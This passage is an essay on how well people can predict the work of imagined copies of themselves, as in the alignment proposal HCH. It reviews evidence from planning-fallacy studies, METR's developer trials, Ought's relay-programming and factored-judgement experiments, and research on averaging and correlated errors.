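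Yet the correlation between the students' best estimates and their actual times was 0.77, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line fit. Students who predicted later dates than their classmates usually did finish later, and the main problem was that nearly everyone was too optimistic. Self-prediction would therefore help a researcher who only wanted to know whether lemma A is harder than lemma B, but it wouldn't help much in judging whether either can be done in 15 minutes.

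A thesis is an unusual task, so Buehler and colleagues also asked about a hundred students to name a school project and another task that they meant to finish within a week. On average, the students predicted that the school projects would take 5.8 days, but they took 10.7. The other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle or writing to a friend, took 9.2 days instead of the predicted 5.0. The students were on average 74% certain that they would finish their school projects by the predicted time, but only 37% did. Telling half of the students that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, which suggests that the others weren't just trying to look efficient.

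### Why the plan crowds out the past

Buehler and colleagues then asked 78 students to think aloud while they predicted when they would finish a school project. Psychologists generally trust what people say while thinking more than explanations they give later. About 71% of the thoughts the students voiced were plans for doing the work. One student, for example, planned to start on Tuesday, get as much done as possible and finish the rest on Wednesday. Only 3% of the thoughts were about problems that might come up, and 1% were about problems that had come up before.

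This looks very much like mental simulation. The students imagined doing the task step by step, with each step leading to the next. A plan contains the steps a person expects to take, but most delays come from something else. Many things could cause a delay, and each is fairly unlikely, so it seems reasonable to leave any particular one out. Leaving them all out gives the time the job would take if nothing went wrong.

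Hugh's picture of his copy has the same structure. He imagines the copy reading the lemma, trying the obvious approach, seeing that it fails and splitting the problem. He probably doesn't imagine the copy losing four minutes to a sign error, although he often makes sign errors.

When the researchers asked, most of the students could recall missing an earlier prediction, and that experience could have corrected their new ones. But they blamed their own lateness on causes that raters judged more temporary and more specific to the occasion than those they gave for a friend's lateness. For example, a visit from the in-laws delays this week's work but doesn't affect next week's.

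In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues tried to get people to use their past experience when making predictions. They gave 123 students one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. One group just predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such assignments. A third group also recalled this, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they behaved as usual, and described how that might happen.

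The first group predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Recalling the past made almost no difference: the second group predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. The third group predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. In that group, 60% finished by the time they had predicted, compared with 29% of the first group.

However, the average error in either direction was about the same in all three groups, at a little under or exactly two days. The third group was no longer too optimistic on average, but some of its members were now too pessimistic by as much as others were too hopeful, so the exercise hadn't made their predictions for this particular job more accurate. Following their history too closely would also have made their predictions too pessimistic. Students said they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but they finished the tutorial about three days before a one-week deadline and five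 days before a two-week one. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends the standard remedy of asking only how long similar projects took, and this result is a small reason to be cautious about it.

Outsiders tended to be too pessimistic. Buehler and colleagues gave each of 123 other students the details of someone from the first group, including that person's own prediction, and asked when the person would finish. On average they predicted 8.5 days, but the true figure was 6.8. They mentioned the person's past record far more often than the person had, and were about four times as likely to mention possible problems, but their average error was no smaller than that of the people predicting for themselves. A researcher who tries to think of the copy as somebody else might therefore avoid the optimism but still not know whether the copy will finish.

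### Whether these delays apply to a copy

The experiments with students measured when they finished, not how long they worked. A student can finish an hour-long tutorial four days late because of other commitments, even if the tutorial itself takes no longer than expected. The copy in the thought experiment has no other commitments. If interruptions caused most of the students' lateness, the planning fallacy would have little relevance to a copy who works only on lemma Ab.

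This objection has some force, so the thesis figures don't justify multiplying the copy's 15 minutes by 55.5/33.9, or about 1.6. But people who imagine a job going to plan leave out wrong turns in the work as well as interruptions. A fixed time limit also makes any overrun more serious. A student who misses a predicted date can hand in the same thesis three weeks later, but a copy who needs 20 minutes and has 15 hands in an unfinished proof, or spends the last two minutes writing notes on it.

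Listing the parts of a job can help people estimate how long it will take. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tested this in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004), with tasks such as holiday shopping, getting ready for a date, formatting a document and preparing food. People who first listed the components gave longer estimates, and in some cases less biased ones. The effect depended on how many components the task had, which fits the idea that people forget parts when they think of the whole task. Forsyth and Burt (2008) reported a similar improvement when people estimated the time for each part separately and added up the times.

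The copies in HCH are supposed to split up tasks anyway, but this may not favour the method, because a person can list only the parts they already know about. Somebody who has formatted a hundred documents knows there will be footnotes, but Hugh doesn't know that lemma A needs Aa, Ab and Ac until he has worked on it for a while. If he could list all the steps of the proof in advance, he would hardly need the copies.

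Talking a forecast over with other people doesn't seem to help either. *Collaborative Planning and Prediction* (Buehler, Messervey and Griffin, 2005) compared forecasts people made alone with those they made after discussing a joint task. Discussion made the forecasts more optimistic, apparently because group members concentrated on what would help them succeed. If several researchers who like a proposal imagine their copies together, they may agree partly because they have rehearsed the same plan.

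*Backward planning*, a later study of whether people forecast better when they plan a job from end to beginning, cites research that found the same tendency to underestimate in personal, academic and work-related tasks. The evidence for the proposed remedies is more mixed. Kruger and Evans reduced the bias in only some of their experiments, and the third group in Buehler and colleagues' tutorial experiment became less biased but no more accurate.

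### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

A trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, comes closer to the copy's situation, because it measured hours of work and the participants were experts working on projects they knew well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real jobs, mostly bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that job. They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average.

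The effect that Becker and colleagues wanted to measure is

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so a negative S means that AI saves time. The programmers' forecasts implied an S of −24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%. In other words, on a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it and afterwards believed that they had needed 80, but they had actually needed about 119.

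Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%, even though both groups knew the trial's design and had a financial incentive to be accurate.

As with the theses, the programmers' forecasts helped predict which jobs would take longest. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between forecast and actual times when AI was allowed, and 0.59 when it wasn't. Individual forecasts could still be far off, and they weren't always too optimistic. One programmer, who had to fix a function that treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence, forecast 45 minutes with AI or an hour without. After a coin flip assigned the job to be done without AI, it took 24 minutes.

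These experts could rank their jobs fairly well, but they were wrong about whether a change in their working conditions sped them up or slowed them down, and several weeks of experience barely changed their opinion. One likely reason is that nobody does the same job twice. A programmer who fixes a bug with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it, and can only imagine the answer. This problem is worse for someone imagining a copy of themselves. The copy loses the person's memory, context and colleagues and has only ten minutes, which is a much bigger change than adding an AI tool, and the person has never worked under those conditions.

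The trial had only 16 programmers, who worked on large, mature projects that they knew extremely well, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues listed the programmers' familiarity with their projects among the likely causes of the slowdown, and warned readers not to generalise to other settings. But the programmers' self-assessment was wrong even if the true slowdown was only 2%, because they believed afterwards that AI had saved them a fifth of their time.

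### What changed in METR's follow-up

The slowdown itself has probably disappeared. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the outcome in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they didn't trust it.

METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut working time by 18% for the ten programmers who returned, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. It estimated a 4% cut for the new programmers, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thought the true savings were likely larger than these estimates.

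The reason was that the programmers had begun to avoid working without AI. More of them declined to take part, especially since METR had lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some jobs because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the jobs that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Some also ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, which made it hard for them to say how long each job had taken.

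This makes the second trial a poor test of self-prediction. The programmers decided which jobs to hold back by imagining how long each would take without AI, so the trial lost the jobs where they expected AI to make the biggest difference. They may have been right about those jobs. The original forecast of a 24% time saving also falls well within the later interval for the returning programmers. They could have been broadly right about how the tools would develop but wrong about the tools they had in early 2025, though the data can't distinguish that from luck.

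In METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all had eight hours to speed up a script for training AI models, and METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. Giving everyone the same task stopped people from choosing their jobs, but the study didn't test work without AI, which is the case the programmers had misjudged.

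METR (2026) came close to asking people to imagine copies of themselves when it surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how much AI added to the value of their work. It put the question in several ways. In one version, METR asked how many months they would have needed to produce last month's work without AI. In another, it asked them to suppose that their team had to replace them with people who had the same skills and knowledge but no AI, and "how many copies of you would it need to hire?"

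METR expected the second question to produce larger numbers. Someone who would need two months alone should need more than two copies to finish in one month, because the copies have to divide the work and keep each other informed. But people's answers for copies weren't obviously higher than their answers for months. The median respondent put the gain in value at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

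The sample wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many respondents complained that the survey was tiring. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at published work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Still, many respondents seem to have treated two copies working for one month as worth the same as one person working for two months, as if nothing would be lost in handing work between copies.

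## Passing work between copies that share no memory

A copy who takes over from another copy starts with only what the other one wrote down, whereas someone who works alone for two months starts each morning remembering most of the previous day's work.

### What the notes leave out

Suppose Hugh spends ten minutes on lemma Ab and runs out of time. He tried induction, which failed at the second step. He suspects the lemma is false for small numbers but can't say why, and he has checked n = 3 in his head without much care. He writes, "Induction fails. Try small cases." The next Hugh is just as good a mathematician, but he doesn't know which step failed or that the first Hugh checked n = 3, so he may well repeat both attempts. A fuller note would help, but it would take minutes from the first Hugh's turn to write and from the second's to read.

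Even perfect notes therefore have a cost. If a turn lasts T minutes, and each copy spends r minutes reading and w minutes writing, the whole job takes

T / (T − r − w)

times as long as it would take one person who never had to stop. With ten-minute turns, four minutes of reading and two of writing, the job takes 2.5 times as long. With 30-minute turns and the same notes, it takes only 1.25 times as long. Anything the notes leave out adds to the cost, because later copies have to rediscover it.

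Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, suggested turning this question into a game for programmers called relay programming. He expected the slowdown to depend on the task and, heavily, on the length of a turn. Ten-second turns seemed impossible to him, and two-week turns quite a bit easier. He thought that building the visible part of a web application might take less than twice as long in ten-minute turns, since the steps come in an obvious order and each needs little context. But he doubted that any number of copies of himself working ten minutes each could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation tools.

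### The relay experiment

Ought ran the game from September to November 2018, with Ben Goldhaber in charge. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require both an insight and a short computer program. The first player received only the puzzle. Every ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the work took over the same Google document and code editor, until somebody found the right answer, which the website could check.

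In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. The organisers estimated that one of their players working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for a problem. Four of the relays show how much the results varied:

| Problem | Turns | Relay time at ten minutes a turn | Estimated solo time, all problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
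| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | 20–90 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 70 minutes | 20–90 minutes | Good progress, unsolved |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 130 minutes | 20–90 minutes | Wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 410 minutes | 20–90 minutes | Unsolved |

The Prize Strings problem is to count the 30-day attendance records that would win a school prize, if a pupil loses the prize by being late more than once or absent three days in a row. It suits a relay because a player who works out how to extend the count by one day can pass on that rule, and the next player needs little else. The players quickly built on each other's work and finished in about the time one person might have taken.

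In the puzzle Pandigital Step Numbers, players had to count the numbers below 10^40 that use every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program had to track which digits each number had already used, and one line wrongly recorded the first digit as unused. The players made substantial progress on the rest of the problem, but the faulty line was still there when the 41st player finished. By then the relay had taken more than four times as long as the organisers' highest estimate for one person. To find the error, a player would have had to understand both the puzzle and the code within ten minutes, with no clue in the notes about where to look.

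Solving four problems out of 40 still makes the relay look worse than it was. The 48 hours average out to 72 minutes per problem, and one person might have needed that long. In a slightly earlier count of 281 turns, 15 of the 40 problems had received fewer than five turns each (Ought, 2018). Even a relay that took only twice as long as a single person would have left many of these problems unfinished. The results therefore can't show how much a relay slows work down in general.

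John Wentworth heard a bleaker account from one of the players. In his retelling, people spent their turns catching up and repeating each other's work, until eventually one person, usually the same one, ignored the document and solved the whole problem alone. Wentworth said turns lasted five minutes, though he wasn't sure. They actually lasted ten, so a player who needed four minutes to read and write notes would have had six minutes left rather than one. His account fits the longer relays, where the notes often became a mess, but not Prize Strings.

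Wentworth also recalled telling Christiano in the summer of 2019 that Ought's upcoming experiment would fail. The relay had ended the previous November, so either he misremembered the date or he meant a different experiment.

### A forecast based on two copies

Rohin Shah made his forecast before the relay began, in a Facebook comment that he reposted years later. Shlegeris had proposed a puzzle about finding the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to form exactly five cubes. Shlegeris didn't know how to solve it, but was 75% confident he could within five hours. Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would take alone. If Shah also needed about five hours, the relay would need more than 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players.

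His reason was that explaining things is hard "even between two copies of me" when one copy knows the answer and the other doesn't, and much harder between different people. His intuition was that the relay would never solve the puzzle unless it happened to include an expert who could solve it in a single turn. He added that this intuition must be wrong somehow, because he wasn't properly imagining the clever strategies players might develop, but he expected those strategies to take a long time to appear.

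Shah was more hopeful about a 45-minute problem, because a player should be able to explain its solution in less than ten minutes. He was quite unsure how large the slowdown would be. He thought the fifth player might ignore the first four, work out the answer and leave instructions for later players to write the program.

The relay hardly tested the first half of this forecast. The players worked for a combined 48 hours, so they couldn't have finished a five-hour puzzle if the relay made the work even ten times slower, let alone 50. Their failure on the longest relay is consistent with Shah's figure, but also with a much smaller slowdown.

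The second half of Shah's prediction was moderately accurate. The players attempted problems of roughly the length he had in mind and solved some of them, though only four. His guess about the fifth player closely matches what Wentworth heard, but the players who solved Prize Strings did use each other's work. Shah correctly predicted that people would struggle and gave the right reason, but the experiment doesn't support his figure of 50.

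This is some evidence in favour of the imagined-copies method, at least on a small scale. Shah imagined one copy explaining one thing to another, which is close to familiar situations such as explaining an idea to a colleague. He didn't need to picture 1,500 people to see that each handover would take a lot of time. But he couldn't imagine how the players might adapt. Looking back, he felt they could have done significantly better with a good protocol agreed in advance, though he wasn't highly confident of this.

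### How copies would differ from these players

Goldhaber called the relay exploratory and didn't think it settled much. He couldn't tell whether the players had struggled because of the puzzles, the software or the make-up of the teams, and nobody had run a controlled comparison with people working alone. Ought noted that some players couldn't have solved these puzzles even without the relay, and that players were reluctant to trust strangers' code, which sometimes contained bugs. Most people also needed several turns to learn that the team did better when they made a small contribution and left things tidy for the next player. Most volunteers worked on only a few problems, so many never got that practice.

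A team of copies would avoid some of these difficulties. If the original can solve Project Euler puzzles, so can every copy. All the copies write code in the same style, and if the original practises relays beforehand, every copy starts with that experience. Copies of a good programmer would probably do better than these volunteers did, but they would still begin each turn without knowing what the previous copy had been thinking.

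One player's experience suggests that this would remain a serious problem. They said the relay felt much like coming back to a problem they had dropped themselves. If they hadn't written down what they had tried and what to do next, they had to work it out again. In the relay, they sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and a few times reading it took their entire turn. They did best when somebody had left a self-contained job. On one puzzle about prime numbers, for example, the next step was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which they could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

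Goldhaber made the same comparison with his own projects, which he described as a relay between past, present and future versions of himself. But people who return to their own work usually remember something about it, while a fresh copy remembers nothing. A reader suggested separating the effect of dividing work between different people from the effect of dividing it between one person's sessions. That would show how much of the loss comes from working with strangers and how much from relying on notes.

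Players found ways to write better notes. They crossed out dead ends and used brackets to label comments, so the next person could see what to skip. Ought found three habits helpful: spending part of a turn planning the next player's turn, writing tests for each piece of the program, and keeping a task list that marked which tasks were ready to start. On one puzzle, several players spent their turns mainly tidying the document. Tidying may have been the best use of their time, but it also shows why the relay was slow.

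Hospitals have a similar problem whenever a doctor's shift ends. In a 2014 study, Amy Starmer and colleagues trained junior doctors at nine hospitals to hand over patients in a fixed order. The outgoing doctor said how ill the patient was, summarised the case, listed what needed doing and explained what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeated the main points back. Medical errors fell by 23%, though the study compared periods before and after the training, so other changes may have contributed. Copies could follow most of this routine, but a copy whose time had already run out couldn't check that the next one had understood.

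Fuller explanations don't always help. The anthropologist Maxime Derex and colleagues asked people to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving weights along its spokes. Each person could pass on only limited information to the next. The wheels got faster along the chain, but people's understanding of why they worked didn't improve. Letting people pass on their theories too sometimes made the next person do worse, perhaps because it discouraged them from experimenting. Copies might likewise improve a design without any of them understanding it, which is what worried Yudkowsky.

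### Workers who see only one piece

Every player in the relay could read the whole puzzle, but most of the copies in HCH see only a subquestion. Ought tested this condition with a web app called Mosaic, which showed each participant only one question from a tree. In late 2018, seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations took part in each of seven one-hour sessions. They worked mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work.

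Ought reported that questions one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one or two hours. That is roughly 12 times as long in elapsed time, and the slowdown in total working hours was greater if several people worked on a question at once. The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought was confident that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and judged factored cognition to be "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also came to think the 90-second limit had made people frantic. It preferred to limit how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters each, which would still force them to split up the work.

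In March 2019, Ought switched from asking people to produce answers this way to asking them to judge answers. Any interesting task had needed an enormous tree, and checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a task in which a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review gave different answers, one honest and one deliberately misleading. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge with the same limits had to decide which of the two answers was honest.

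These trees also became too large. In one, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without answering the original question. Ought had hoped good strategies would emerge as people played, but many of the strategies players found worked only for this game. Ought concluded that it hadn't yet shown the method worked reliably. It then let the two experts agree on a single branch of the tree to explore, so that games could finish.

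Ought next tried much smaller trees, with a structure that an expert prepared in advance. The expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. They built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was to be true. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

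Ought (2020) analysed 2,722 judgements on 49 of these claims. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, as expected. With two-level arguments of about four steps each, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. That suggests people can sometimes spot a bad argument without seeing all of it. But Ought chose the rules for combining the judgements after seeing the data, and the result depended heavily on those rules. Under another plausible rule, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, compared with about half of all the claims.

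Ought also couldn't show that two-level arguments worked better than one-level arguments. This is a significant gap, because HCH depends on extra levels making the group more capable. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, and the two levels may have been too similar. Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited two-level trees, so the results are weak evidence about harder questions.

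The mistakes show how a worker can lose essential information without realising it. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", so a judge who saw only these had good reason to believe it. The reviewer meant that they were immature adults. If S is the claim, q the quotations and t the whole review, Ought described cases like this as

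P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The claim looks more likely than not to someone who has seen only the quotations, but very unlikely to anyone who has read the review. The second expert could object only by quoting up to 200 characters, and the clues to the characters' ages were scattered through a much longer text. A cleverer judge wouldn't necessarily have done better, because the quotations didn't contain the necessary information. A copy given only the quotations would have the same difficulty, even if the person it came from had read the entire review.

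Hugh's lemmas are less vulnerable to this, because each contains everything needed to prove or disprove it. The comparison of two transport systems is more like the film reviews, because a worker assessing one bus route may not know which facts about it matter to the city. After this experiment, Ought turned to forecasting and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant. Ought's later tools for dividing up tasks use language models instead of people.

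### How small errors add up

The faulty line in Pandigital Step Numbers shows what one mistake can do to a long chain of work. A large tree gives people many more chances to make one. Suppose that everyone in a tree can ask ten questions and that the tree has four levels. It then contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 subtasks. If each worker succeeds 99% of the time, if their errors are independent, and if the final answer is right only when every subtask succeeds, the chance of a right answer is

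0.99^1,111 ≈ 0.000014,

or about 0.001%. Someone who pictures one copy doing one job will correctly expect it to go well, but a tree of these reliable workers would fail almost every time.

Ought recognised this problem in its own experiments and began looking into giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote. If three people try each subtask independently, the majority is right with probability

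0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997.

Having three workers vote on each subtask cuts the error rate per subtask from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000, and raises the chance that all 1,111 succeed to about 72%. This takes 3,333 workers. For the 10,101 workers in Ought's thought experiment about 15-minute copies, three tries per subtask would give only a 5% chance of complete success, but five would give about 91%. Voting can therefore make a fairly large tree of subtasks likely to succeed with a manageable number of workers, if the assumptions hold.

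The assumption that one error ruins the final result is often too pessimistic, because a copy higher up may notice that an answer makes no sense, and some wrong answers don't affect the result. The tree can also include tests, as the better relays did.

The assumption that the three tries are independent is too optimistic, especially for copies, who tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each worker still fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from something that misleads all three workers at once, such as an ambiguous question. The chance that all 1,111 subtasks succeed then falls from 72% to about 25%. If the three workers always make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help, and the chance falls back to 0.001%.

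Voting also requires comparable answers. Three copies can vote on whether a lemma is true, but three sets of half-finished notes may each contain a different useful idea, and somebody would have to use a turn to read them all.

Finally, voting helps only when each worker is more likely to be right than wrong. If workers get a subtask right 40% of the time, a majority of three gets it right only about 35% of the time. Ought's judges seem to have had this problem with false claims. They disagreed widely, but their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even when the claim was false. Averaging would have let through more false claims, so the rule that worked best gave most weight to the most sceptical judge. That rule also rejected more than half of the true claims.

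## How much identical minds add to each other's judgement

Ought's judges were different people, so a sceptical judge could make up for a gullible one. Ten copies of Hugh checking the same proof would all have his training and his bad habits, which is why Steiner worried that HCH would have one psychology throughout. Nobody can test copies of a person, but psychologists can ask one person the same question several times and compare the average answer with the average from several people.

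The comparison matters only when several copies answer the same question. Ten Hughs who each work on a different lemma can get more done than one Hugh, even if they all tend to make the same mistakes.

### The limit on averaging

Suppose Hugh guesses how many beans are in a jar. Part of his error is a lasting bias. Perhaps he pictures volumes badly and always guesses high, while somebody else always guesses low. The rest is noise, which changes with each guess. Let B be the variance of the bias across people, and W the variance of the noise in one person's guesses. Assume for now that biases average to zero across the population, and that the noise in one guess is unrelated to the noise in the next.

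The expected squared error of a single guess is then B + W. If one person guesses n times, averaging reduces the noise but leaves the bias, so the expected squared error is

B + W/n.

If m different people guess once each, their biases also tend to cancel, which leaves

(B + W)/m.

With unlimited guesses from one person, the noise disappears and the error is B. To find how many different people would do equally well, set (B + W)/m equal to B, which gives

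m = 1 + W/B.

For example, let B be 400 and W be 200. The expected squared errors are:

| Guesses averaged | All by one person | Each by a different person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 500 | 300 |
| 10 | 420 | 60 |
| Unlimited | 400 | 0 |

Averaging unlimited guesses by one person is as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1 + 200/400, or 1.5, people. It reduces a typical error from about 24 beans to 20, while averaging ten people's guesses reduces it to about 8.

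In practice, nearly everybody may make the same mistake, such as forgetting how tightly beans pack together. If this makes guesses 10 beans too low on average, it adds 10², or 100, to every squared error in the table. Averaging doesn't remove this error, whether the guesses come from one person or many. Unlimited guesses by one person are still worth as much as 1.5 people, but even the average of an unlimited crowd now has a squared error of 100.

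These figures describe a typical person. Someone with an unusually small bias on a particular question would do better, so it matters whom the developers copy. They would have to find that person by checking records of past guesses, because people can't detect their own lasting bias by guessing again.

### What happens when people guess again

In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess either immediately or three weeks later. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) gives the average squared errors from the original data. When people guessed again immediately, the error was 555 for the first guess, 638 for the second and 508 for the average of the two. When they waited three weeks, the figures were 542,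 610 and 447. The error of the averaged guess was therefore about 8% lower than that of the first guess without a delay, and about 18% lower with one.

In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 471 students who guessed again immediately and 140 who waited three weeks. Averaging the two guesses helped both groups, but the evidence that waiting made it more helpful was mixed. Averaging improved on the first guess by almost the same amount without a delay (48 points) as with one (50 points), although waiting did increase the improvement over the second guess.

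Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) ran a much larger test in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, using about 1.2 million estimates from contests that a Dutch casino chain held in 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors guessed how many small objects were in a container shaped like a champagne glass, and the closest guesses shared €100,000. Many people entered several times. Because some guesses were enormous, the analysis used the logarithms of the estimates.

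The average of ten guesses by one person was about as accurate as the average of 1.6 to 2.0 different people's guesses, depending on the year. Unlimited guesses would have matched 1.6 to 2.1 people. Some of this benefit came from people getting better at the task. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that, without that improvement, unlimited guesses would match only about 1.5 people, so the lasting bias had about twice the variance of the noise, as in the bean example.

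The contests also show how large a shared bias can be. In 2015 the geometric mean (an average that gives less weight to huge guesses) of more than 400,000 estimates was 86% too high, and it was more accurate than only about half of the individual estimates. In the two earlier years the crowd guessed too low, by 19% and 32%.

The blog post *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports a similar gap between averaging one person's guesses and averaging two people's. Nearly 7,000 readers guessed the distance from Paris to Moscow twice. Their first guesses were off by 918 km on average. Averaging each reader's two guesses reduced the error only to 916 km, while averaging the guesses of two randomly paired readers reduced it to 714 km. The survey asked only this one question, and the result for a reader's own two guesses depended on the kind of average used.

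### Why waiting helps, and what it means for copies

When casino visitors submitted two guesses at the same time, the correlation between them was above 0.8. For guesses several weeks apart, it was about 0.5. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that the time-dependent part of the similarity halved about every eight days. If people could wait as long as they liked between guesses, unlimited guesses from one person would be worth as much as single guesses from 1.75 to 1.99 people. The visitors chose when to guess, though, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't.

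Someone who guesses again after a minute still remembers the first guess and the reasons for it. After a few weeks, they have forgotten some of this and may think of other considerations. Forgetting helps because it makes the second guess less of a repetition.

Copies who start from the same moment have one advantage over a person guessing twice, because they have no earlier guess to cling to. A 1930s experiment by the psychologist J. R. Stroop suggests that this could matter a great deal. He had people rank identical-looking weights by heaviness, some doing so up to 50 times. Herzog and Hertwig explain in *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* that people couldn't remember their earlier rankings because the weights looked alike. Averaging one person's rankings then helped as much as averaging different people's. Lasting bias seems to have been unimportant in this task, so W/B was large.

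But the copies also share whatever was on Hugh's mind when he was copied. If he had just read about a jar that held far fewer beans than it seemed to, every copy would remember this and might guess low. This influence would fade for Hugh within a few weeks, but it works like a lasting bias in copies made that day.

The formula can include this effect. Let s be the share of the noise variance that all the copies have in common. Unlimited copies then have a squared error of B + sW, so they are worth

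(B + W)/(B + sW)

different people. In the bean example, if half the noise is common to all the copies, they are worth 600/500, or 1.2 people. If all of it is, they are worth exactly one. This last case fits the original definition of HCH, in which the machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would. Asking it the same question ten times would produce the same answer ten times. An imitation with some randomness in it would vary more, and developers could reduce s by copying Hugh in different weeks. A researcher who pictures ten identical copies approving a plan, however, has pictured little more than one approval.

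### Votes on yes-or-no questions

A person's own repeated answers also help less than answers from other people when the question has only two possible answers. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, showed 113 people 80 pairs of faces and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. Everyone took the whole test three times in one session and rated their confidence, so the researchers could average their ratings.

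People were right 81.8% of the time on their first attempt. Combining each person's three answers raised accuracy to 84.0%, and combining the answers of three different people raised it to 88.5%. In another group, waiting about a week between tests brought no clear extra benefit. Combining one person's answers could correct a mistake only if that person sometimes got the pair right, and some people got the same pair wrong all three times.

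A majority vote among copies can therefore stop improving well short of certainty. Suppose that Hugh judges 70% of proofs correctly. On four proofs in five, he is right 80% of the time. The remaining proofs contain a kind of step that usually misleads him, and he is right about only 30% of those. This gives the overall figure of

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70.

A very large group of copies will nearly always vote correctly on the first kind of proof and wrongly on the second, so its majority is right about 80% of the time, and adding more copies doesn't help. Three copies reach 76% and eleven 81%. Eleven do slightly better than a million because a small group sometimes gets a misleading proof right by luck.

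If eleven mathematicians were also each right 70% of the time but made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 92% of the time, and its accuracy would approach 100% as the group grew. The correlation between two Hughs' mistakes in this example is only about 0.19, yet one proof in five is still one that the copies will almost certainly misjudge.

If ρ is the average correlation between two voters' mistakes, then N votes carry about as much information as

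N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight votes with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6. Even unlimited votes would count as only 1/ρ, or 3.3. The limit on averaging follows from the same formula, because the correlation between one person's guesses is B/(B + W), and 1 divided by this is 1 + W/B. The formula describes how much the share of correct votes varies, so it doesn't directly give the chance that the majority is right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the corresponding result for votes. If each voter is right with probability p, the variance of that share approaches p(1 − p)ρ as the group grows, instead of zero. Language models have the same problem, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation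 of about 0.9 between errors in repeated answers from one model.

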